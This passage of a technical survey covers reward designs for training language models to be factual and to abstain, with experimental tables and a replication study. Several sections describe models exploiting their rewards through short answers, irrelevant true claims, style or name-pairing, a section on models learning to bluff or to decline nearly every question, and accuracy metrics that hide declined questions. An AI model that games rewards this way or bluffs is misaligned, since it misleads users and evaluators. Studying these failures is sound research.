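On-policy training avoids relying on outdated answers because the judge scores new ones throughout training, so a newly invented detail can immediately lower the trained model's reward.

The drawback is that the judge has to run at every training step. In a small example from Fan and colleagues, 100 updates with three questions each, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer require 24,000 sentence checks. The judge's mistakes also matter more. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, answers containing such claims receive higher rewards, the model writes more of them, and the judge can repeat its mistake more often in the next batch. Offline training avoids this loop because the judge never checks the model's new answers.

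### Entailment as a reward

In an early example, Roit and colleagues (2023) rewarded article summaries using a textual-entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. All the evidence is in the article, so the model does not need to search for any. The reward therefore measures faithfulness to the article, not factuality.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the idea to the reasoning that many newer models write before answering. Its method, FSPO, splits this reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence entails each one. It adds the result to a reward for a correct final answer, since that reward alone gives very sparse feedback. A request to describe a hospital or a person's life has no single correct answer and comes with no document to check against, so a system that scores long answers has to find its own evidence.

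### A reward that counts claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built such a reward at Meta and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. Amatya and colleagues call it FactGRPO. An answer in the wrong format receives −1. Any other answer, with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, receives

$$R=\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

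The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the term therefore rewards length at equal precision. At 80% precision, an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 8/11, or 0.73, while one with 16 of 20 supported scores 16/21, or 0.76. An answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.75, less than the 20-claim answer with four unsupported claims. The effect soon fades with length, and going from 40 to 80 claims at 80% precision adds only 0.01.

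The term still discourages guessing, because an extra claim raises its expected value only if the claim's chance of acceptance exceeds the term's current value, $S/(1+T)$. For the answer with 8 of 10 claims supported, that threshold is 73%, whereas under F1@20 it would be 27%.

The second term rewards detail, because the easiest way for a model to reach high precision is to write less. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the first two terms add up to about 0.95 both for the answer with 8 of 10 claims supported and for one with 16 of 23, so doubling the number of supported claims makes up for a drop in precision from 80% to about 70%.

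The third term is meant to stop a model from scoring well on the first two by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. A language model writes its own answer to the prompt and compares it with the trained model's answer. The trained model earns $\mu$ if its answer is better. The researchers used the untrained version of the model being trained for this comparison. The judge of relevance is therefore no stronger than the model it helps train, unlike the judge of the claims, which is Llama 3.3 70B with Google results.

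The trained model was Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 factual questions that resembled real users' requests. For 3,000 of them, the 8B model wrote ten answers with explicit reasoning and then learned to imitate the most precise one. During reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers to each of the other 4,000 questions. The judge scored the final answers but not the reasoning.

One pass through those questions produces about 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore takes two minutes per answer, so checking them one by one would take more than 500 hours. The researchers sent the extraction, search and verification requests in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. The judge still occupied 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training did.

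The training also used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. This limits the side effect of the first term. If two answers in a group earn 0.73 and two earn 0.76, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. The variant gives them −0.015 and +0.015, so groups with larger reward differences affect training much more.

The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the starting model's.

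| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
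| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline result, a gain of 23 points in precision and 23% more supported claims, comes from the model trained for precision and relevance. Its $\lambda$ is zero, so the detail term did not contribute. The researchers write that rewarding factuality alone taught the model to give shorter, less detailed answers. In the table, the precision-only model made fewer claims in total than the starting model (40.1 against 45.6) but more supported claims (30.0 against 23.5). The detail term let developers choose longer answers at slightly lower precision, but without the relevance term it mainly added true but irrelevant statements.

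Results in the same paper give a rough estimate of how much training on fresh answers helps. DPO on a fixed set of pairs ranked by precision reached 67.8% precision, with 25.7 supported claims and a win rate of 37.8%. The closest on-policy run, which was rewarded only for precision, improved on this by about two points of precision, four supported claims and six points of win rate. Adding the relevance judgement to the reward raised the win rate by another eleven points. Much of the apparent advantage over DPO therefore comes from the reward, and DPO might have gained it too if its pairs had also been chosen for relevance.

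In one published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. After training, the model named no individuals and instead gave the hospital's address and its connection with New York University.

Training and testing both used VeriScore, although different models extracted and verified the claims. Nobody checked the answers by hand because, according to the researchers, it would have cost about $4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains, but their run used a tenth of the published amount of training.

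### Paying only for answers without a contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that partial credit makes factuality rewards easy to exploit, because a model can raise its score by changing its style. They propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Right-or-wrong rewards of this kind had already worked well in mathematics and programming.

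The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer with eight retrieved passages, without extracting claims. This made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The passages come from up to ten web pages that the researchers had saved for each prompt before training, so training needs no web search. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes retrieval from training altogether. It scores answers with a prepared checklist of facts and a reward model for truthfulness, and ties the reward to verified facts that the starting model could already express.

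Avoiding contradiction is a weaker requirement than having support. A true claim about an obscure person no longer counts as an error just because a search found nothing. But a claim that Yo-Yo Ma studied at an invented conservatory also passes, unless one of the saved pages includes where he studied.

The binary reward also treats length differently. Under FactGRPO, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is likely enough to be accepted, but it can never raise the binary reward because it can only introduce a contradiction. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. An answer with five claims then earns the binary reward 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims earns it 36% of the time. A reply of "I don't know" always earns it, so this reward also matters for abstention.

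Only the KL penalty keeps the model writing informative answers. In one experiment with a coefficient of 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short answers, which scored worse in GPT-based comparisons on AlpacaEval. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. But the main run with Qwen3 8B used 0.001 and maintained its AlpacaEval score, so developers probably have to find a safe value by trial and error.

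For Qwen3 8B, the researchers compared the binary reward with several alternatives. The second column gives the share of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over two test sets. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of other abilities, including AlpacaEval, mathematics and programming.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval | Ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
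| DPO on pairs ranked by precision | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding the model with a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10 made it less factual. In one example, correcting the only factual error in an answer raised the rating by 0.1. The binary reward cut the share of unsupported claims by about 39%, slightly more than VeriScore did, without VeriScore's loss on AlpacaEval. The evaluation used different models from those used in training and required support for each claim, so the model did not merely learn to avoid contradicting the saved pages.

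The model trained with the binary reward improved by making fewer claims. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. FactGRPO's answers, by contrast, gained supported claims. Either method serves a reader who wants a short, reliable biography equally well, but the binary reward doesn't help a reader who wants to learn more than before.

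Training mostly preserved the model's other skills. Its scores in mathematics and programming held steady or rose slightly, while its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 85.2. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, the average over the ten tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of these tests, so part of the stability comes from selecting checkpoints with the same tests used to measure it.

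They also tried to separate the effect of the binary form from that of the other changes. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still harmed general quality. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction also harmed it, and the model exploited this reward with less relevant statements. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge could be exploited through style. They conclude that the reward must judge the answer as a whole and give no partial credit.

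The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks, because that baseline, as described, includes no relevance judgement. In the FactGRPO experiments, too, rewarding claims alone lowered the win rate, and adding the relevance term restored it. The full FactGRPO reward might therefore have maintained its AlpacaEval score as well.

*Only Say What You Know* reports a second comparison of the two rewards, which served as baselines for the paper's own method. Training with either reward left the average VeriScore F1 of Qwen3 4B and 8B within a point of its starting value, but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B by about 6.5 points. The final scores for the two rewards were within a point of each other on every model tested, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of reward.

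### Which words earned the reward?

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a biography with the right birthplace but the wrong instrument scores above its group's average, training reinforces both claims. FSPO gives feedback on individual sentences, but many sentences mix true and false claims.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns feedback to the words that make each claim. GPT-4o extracts the claims from the model's reasoning and marks the words they came from. A verifier then gives each claim a support score between 0 and 1, which the method rescales to a value $r$ between −1 and 1.

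The method also estimates whether to trust the verifier. It removes the sentence of evidence most relevant to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably rested on something other than the evidence, such as how plausible the claim sounds. In a pilot study with three verifiers, verdicts were more accurate when removing the evidence changed the score more. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the change in $r$, and $A$ the advantage of the whole answer. The weight of the verdict and the new advantage for the claim's words are

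$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-0.16}{0.2}\right),\qquad \bar{A}=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|$$

where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data.

For example, an answer with an advantage of +1 might call Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. The verifier is given a sentence saying he is a cellist and assigns the claim an $r$ of −0.8. Without that sentence, $r$ rises to 0, so $\Delta$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 0.96. The words about the flute then get an advantage of −0.73, so training makes them less likely while reinforcing the rest of the answer. If the verifier had assigned −0.8 with or without the evidence, $w$ would be 0.31 and the advantage +0.44, so training would still reinforce those words, but less strongly. During training, the correction reversed the sign of the advantage for about 11% of the marked passages.

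Xie and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on mathematical problems and on questions that came with answers and Wikipedia passages. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 17.9 on four tests of factual accuracy. Ordinary GRPO on the same questions, which rewarded only the format and the final answer, raised the average to 23.2, while FARCA raised it to 25.4. Spreading the feedback over whole sentences lowered FARCA's average to 24.4, as did trusting every verdict equally.

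So most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and each of FARCA's two main ideas added about one point. Its gain in mathematics was larger and harder to explain. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, FARCA scored 63.2 and ordinary GRPO scored 53.2, although both trained on the mathematical problems in the ordinary way. Cleaner feedback on facts may also have helped with mathematics, but the training runs may have differed in some way unrelated to facts. That difference could also explain the two-point gain in factual accuracy.

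### Counting instead of judging

FARCA queries GPT-4o about each sentence and runs a verifier twice on each claim. Fan and colleagues ask whether sentence-level feedback needs a language-model judge. In their audit, sentences were more often correct if their subject and object frequently appeared together in a large body of text, and their method, CorVer, relies on this pattern.

A model with half a billion parameters extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and an index of Wikipedia counts how often their words occur close together. The sentence's reward is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. If the extractor finds no usable pair, the reward is also 0. The sentence's tokens receive this reward in addition to rewards for the format and for a final answer that matches a stored one. The developers of the indexing software report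 that each count takes about 20 milliseconds, even in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. At that speed, the 24,000 checks in the earlier example would take eight minutes if run one after another.

The counts don't capture how the subject and object are related. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" and "Yo-Yo Ma never played the cello" produce the same pair and the same reward, so Fan and colleagues treat the counts as a weak signal and rely on the stored answers to guide training.

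CorVer had the highest accuracy of five methods in 17 of 20 tests, which paired each of four models with each of five sets of short factual questions. The table gives averages for Qwen3 4B and 8B. Before training, these models averaged 30.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| CorVer | 35.5% | 1 h 49 min |
| FSPO | 32.0% | 10 h 1 min |
| RLFH | 28.8% | 18 h 53 min |
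| FoRAG | 28.8% | 14 h 5 min |
| KnowRL | 25.6% | 15 h 55 min |

FSPO is the fairest comparison for CorVer, because it also rewards correct final answers alongside its sentence checks. The other three methods had different aims, such as writing better long answers from retrieved documents or abstaining more readily. On Llama 3.1 8B, CorVer's lead over FSPO shrank to about one point. Xie and colleagues found that FSPO performed worse than ordinary GRPO, so its strength as a baseline depends on who trains it and on which data.

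Accuracy also improved on questions that require combining several facts, but the reasoning changed less. On these questions, the precision of Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning, measured by FActScore, rose from 83.7% before training to 85.0% afterwards, with slightly more facts per response. Much of the larger gain in accuracy may come from the reward for correct answers.

For short questions with stored answers, training doesn't need a language model to judge every sentence. A biography has no stored answer to correct the counts, so a model rewarded only by counts could earn high rewards by pairing well-known names, regardless of what it said about them.

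### Experiments and released models

All these studies are experiments in training existing open models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues work at Meta and trained one of Meta's models, but they do not describe how Meta trains the assistants it releases. The binary-reward study has authors at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, but its experiment used models from Alibaba.

Chen, Asai and colleagues take their definition of the hallucination rate from OpenAI, which uses the measure to evaluate its models. How a developer evaluates its models is weak evidence of how it trains them, because it can measure false claims with a model grader without using the grader's verdicts as a reward.

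## Knowledge the trained model lacks, and when it should decline to answer

A judge can establish that a model gave the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai without supplying the right one. A common argument about the limits of feedback starts from this gap:

1. A judge's score often shows that an answer is wrong, but seldom shows what the right answer is.
2. A weaker model cannot reliably produce a fact that it never learned.
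3. Feedback therefore mainly teaches the model to prefer claims it already tends to get right, and to withhold the rest.

The FactTune results fit this conclusion, since biographies improved even for people who appeared nowhere in the training pairs. But both premises have exceptions.

### What a verdict gives away

How much a verdict reveals depends on the number of possible answers. "Wrong" leaves only one possible answer if the question is whether Yo-Yo Ma was born in France or the United States, but it rules out just one of 365 dates if the question is a stranger's birthday.

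On-policy training collects many guesses, though. Suppose a model picks birthdays at random and the developer samples 64 answers per question, as *DeepSeekMath* did for mathematics. The model will guess the right date at least once for about 16% of people, and the reward will then favour that date. Over many passes through the same questions, a judge could teach the model quite a few birthdays this way. Each birthday would take hundreds of verdicts to teach, and the model would learn nothing about the birthdays of people outside the training questions.

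### Facts a model half knows

A model can know a fact to different degrees, though the second premise treats a fact as either learned or not. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to a mid-sized PaLM 2 model with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was right all ten times, "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.

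In their dataset, 24% of the questions were highly known, 23% maybe known, 17% weakly known and 36% unknown. So for 40% of the questions, the model could produce the right answer, but not reliably. The main objection to the argument is that reinforcement learning might get the model to give those answers more reliably.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of training Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with known answers. The model answered either from memory or with retrieved documents in its prompt. The table gives results as percentages of all questions, averaged over four question sets.

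| Training | From memory: correct / wrong / declined | With documents: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Imitating the correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL, with a separate reward for "I don't know" | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers from memory by 4.6 points, but more guessing could explain this gain, so it doesn't necessarily support the objection. After training, the model began to answer the 14.8% of questions it had previously declined. Getting 31% of those right would account for the whole gain, and it already got 38% right on the questions it attempted before training. The case for better recall is stronger with Qwen2.5 7B, which would have needed to get 39% of the newly attempted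 questions right to explain its gain by guessing alone, compared with the 27% it got right on those it had attempted before.

With documents in the prompt, correct answers rose by 14.5 points and wrong ones fell, so guessing can't explain the gain. The fact is often in those documents, and the model has to learn to find and use it. Feedback seems to teach such skills much more readily than it improves recall.

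### What imitation teaches instead

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers can teach it facts it lacks, but may also teach it to assert things it does not know.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model to give the correct answers. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. When the researchers stopped training there, the model had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole training set, and the unknown examples had clearly lowered its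 accuracy on the test questions.

A simple linear formula fitted these results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers are how many known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. The coefficients had the same signs for seven types of question that did not occur in training, so learning where an unfamiliar place is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder. The researchers conclude that the model learns a general tendency to give answers its knowledge doesn't support.

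They also trained the model on one category of facts at a time. The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

| Facts used in training | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

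After 50 training passes over unknown facts, which it had failed to produce in 170 attempts, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had once answered reliably. Training worked best on maybe-known facts, which the model could recall only some of the time. It raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Fine-tuning can thus make maybe-known facts easier to recall, but no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly.

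Later experiments suggest the same. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to imitate correct answers from memory, it gave fewer correct answers and many more wrong ones. The same training raised the number of correct answers when the prompt included documents, as one would expect if the harm comes from training on facts the model has no access to. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another side effect, in which names that a model has just learned as answers become more probable in unrelated contexts.

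The claim is limited because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions, and most of the harm came from repeated passes over the training data that a careful developer would avoid. They did not test DPO, although FLAME's failed experiment with retrieval-aided biographies suggests that preference training can do even more damage. The claim also does not cover imitation in general, since a model can learn format, tone and reasoning from a teacher without learning new facts. It is therefore compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that, for instruction following, imitating GPT-4 worked as well as training on its feedback.

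The same experiments suggest a remedy. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model did not already know half the answers, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer lowered this accuracy.

### When answering pays

Whether a model learns to decline depends on what declining earns. Suppose a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong one $-b$ and an abstention $c$, and the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Answering then earns $pa-(1-p)b$ on average, which beats abstaining when

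$$pa-(1-p)b>c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c+b}{a+b}$$

Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this threshold. The table applies the formula to plain grading and four other schemes, including the reward from *KnowRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason about factual questions.

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if $p$ exceeds |
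|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Test with a stated 75% target | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Kalai and colleagues blame the grading in the first row for the false answers that survive later training. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, however uncertain the model is about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

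"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have used similar penalties. If the target is explicit, a single model can do well at every target by adjusting how readily it answers.

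The binary retrieval-augmented reward is at the other extreme, because answering can never earn more than declining. FactGRPO's claim-counting terms instead encourage answering, since they give nothing to an answer without claims but something to an answer with even one supported claim among many false ones.

The formula assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, TruthRL's threshold falls from 50% to about 44%, because some wrong answers are now rewarded. The formula also assumes that the model can tell how likely it is to be right, which training has to teach it.

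### Three methods that reward declining

KnowRL starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with GRPO. Its reward adds three terms, for the format, the final answer and the factual accuracy of the reasoning. The two-thirds threshold applies to the final-answer term. A model that follows this threshold should decline almost all very hard questions. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO reinforces the abstentions, and a model that is usually wrong will produce many such groups. KnowRL's developers say the supervised stage keeps training stable under this reward.

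The published score on SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues point out that this metric leaves out the questions a model declines. A model that answers everything and gets 1.92% right could reach 4.56% by declining 58% of the questions, as long as it still answered the ones it got right. They found that the released model declines most of the questions in the set.

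*FAITH* (2026) estimates what knowledge a model has before it answers. For each training question, the method samples several answers and measures how consistent they are and how much their meanings vary. It uses these measurements to assign one of four states, depending on whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it. For example, a model that has learned that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello but often answers "flute" has the knowledge without expressing it. The method adds a description of the state to the prompt and trains the model with PPO, adding a reward of +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on the state. For new questions, a separate estimator predicts the state.

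The researchers report better results than their baselines, and found that words such as "known" worked better in the prompt than numerical uncertainty values. They suggest that a language model can interpret such labels more easily. PPO added only 1.20 points of precision on average across four datasets, so most of the method's advantage must come from its other stages. Amatya and colleagues' rebuilt version never declined a question.

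TruthRL has the simplest design. It uses ordinary GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Whether training reinforces an abstention depends on the other attempts in the group. If one attempt in a group of four is wrong and three are abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions score above the mean and training reinforces them. If two attempts are correct and two are abstentions, the mean is 0.5 and training discourages the abstentions. A reward that scores abstentions and wrong answers alike can't favour the abstentions in the first group, and a model trained with such a reward soon stopped declining at all.

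Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG, the dataset it trained on, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
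| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The model declined more often as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only about one point. Raising it further to 3/4 removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

A more elaborate version gave full reward for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all of 256 attempts before training. It did slightly worse, with the average difference between correct and wrong answers falling from 25.6 to 23.2 points. The researchers suspect that these labels of what the model doesn't know go out of date as the model changes. The labels are also rough, because a model guessing birthdays at random would get the right date at least once in 256 attempts for about half of all people, and the method would count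 those birthdays as known.

TruthRL's caution transferred reasonably well to other subjects. On a test of grade-school mathematics, correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed declined to answer 91.3% of the same problems, though it could have solved most of them before the fine-tuning.

### Counting the questions a model declines

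On CRAG without documents, TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 47% to 70%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 401 | 445 | 154 |
| After training | 387 | 163 | 450 |

The trained model answered 14 fewer questions correctly. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose because it stopped giving 282 wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues' remedy also raises accuracy on attempted questions but reduces the total number of correct answers. Their model attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36% of all questions, while the ordinary model got 43% right.

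For many uses this is still an improvement, since a doctor may well prefer 282 fewer false answers to 14 more correct ones. But readers can judge the trade-off only if the results include the shares of all questions that were answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show the loss of correct answers, and accuracy on all questions doesn't show the drop in errors. For long answers, the equivalent figures are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per prompt, counting a refusal as zero claims.

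A combined score doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on a choice about how heavily to penalise wrong answers. Wei and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, TruthRL scored slightly below zero with both models, with and without documents, so by this measure declining every question would have been better.

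### Withholding part of an answer

A biography written by a model usually mixes correct and incorrect claims, so refusing to write one withholds much that is correct. *Only Say What You Know* trains models to judge their own reasoning step by step and leave the doubtful parts out of the final answer, an approach it calls calibration-aware generation.

Each training example starts with a model reasoning about a prompt and answering it. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" depending on the share of its claims that have support. GPT-5 then edits the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labelled reasoning and the edited answer, so it has to predict the labels itself on a new prompt. Smaller models go through a further stage in which a stronger teacher corrects the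 word choices in their own outputs.

In a check of 1,000 answers, editing alone raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the edited answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The method avoids the harm that Gekhman and colleagues describe because the facts in the example answers come from the model in training, even though the stronger model shapes those answers.

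The first stage raised the average VeriScore F1 of Qwen3 8B from 65.6 to 69.1, and the second to 70.6. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8 with the first stage alone. Models trained to either answer or abstain did far worse, at 30.2 and 24.2, but F1 scores a refusal as zero, as right-or-wrong grading does. VeriScore also produced the training labels, so part of the gain may be specific to it.

### Bluffing and giving up

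The abstention rule treats each question separately and the model's chance of success as fixed. During training, that chance can change, and an update on one question affects the answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examine how this can lead to a model that bluffs or one that declines to answer any question.

In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which is rewarded without a check. If the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt to find a failing input earns $r$ with probability $p$. Training should therefore favour bluffing when $pr<b$.

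With $b=0.3$ and a model whose attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time, honest attempts should be worthwhile once $r$ exceeds about 0.41. At $r=0.39$, the share of buggy programs the model identified fell from 66% to zero within 20 training steps. At $r=0.82$, the share ended at 74%. At $r=1.23$, it reached 93%, but by then the model also called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

Near the threshold, the other questions matter too. On programs that really are correct, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it there makes the model more likely to say it everywhere. To a first approximation, a GRPO step makes the model more honest when

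$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the current success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull from correct programs. This pull fades as the model settles its answers on those programs. At $r=0.51$, above the simple threshold, the model first stopped reporting bugs almost entirely and then recovered to 39% by step 100.

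The "race" in the title is between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts getting better. In a set of logic puzzles, four training runs started slightly below the threshold with a checker that rewarded only valid attempts, and all four recovered from an early fall in honesty. Another four rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing. The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart, since a simple classifier fitted to their internal activations before training still separated the cases afterwards.

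In the abstention experiment, the answer with a guaranteed payoff is instead "I don't know". A model with 1.5 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for solving a grade-school mathematics problem correctly, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Its initial accuracy was 70.1%, so by the threshold formula, the break-even penalty is $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34.

With penalties of 0.6 and 1.9, the trained model declined at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of 9.4, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the rule for single questions, it should have answered those. The model had learned a general preference for declining, much as the model in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment had learned a general habit of asserting.

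A penalty of 2.9 was slightly too high for the model's initial accuracy, yet the model still answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, before it learned to decline most problems. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with generous rewards for honest attempts and making them stricter once the success rate has risen. Their models were small, and most of the thresholds are based on one or two runs.

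They did not test factual recall, where training seems less likely to make up for a penalty that is too strict for the starting model. If the model never learned the facts in question, its success rate will stay low and the penalty will probably remain too strict.

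## Independent replication of the reported gains

The teams that devised the methods reported most of the gains described so far, and each team chose its own model, questions and scorer. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They rebuilt each one in its original set-up as far as the released material allowed, then applied each method to the same model and compared the results on a common test. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model on the common test.

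### Each method in its own set-up

The table compares the main published results with those of the replication. Alpaca-Fact is the set of factual prompts from AlpacaEval.

| Method | Measure | Published | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, Gemma 2B retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
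| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA, correct among attempts | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
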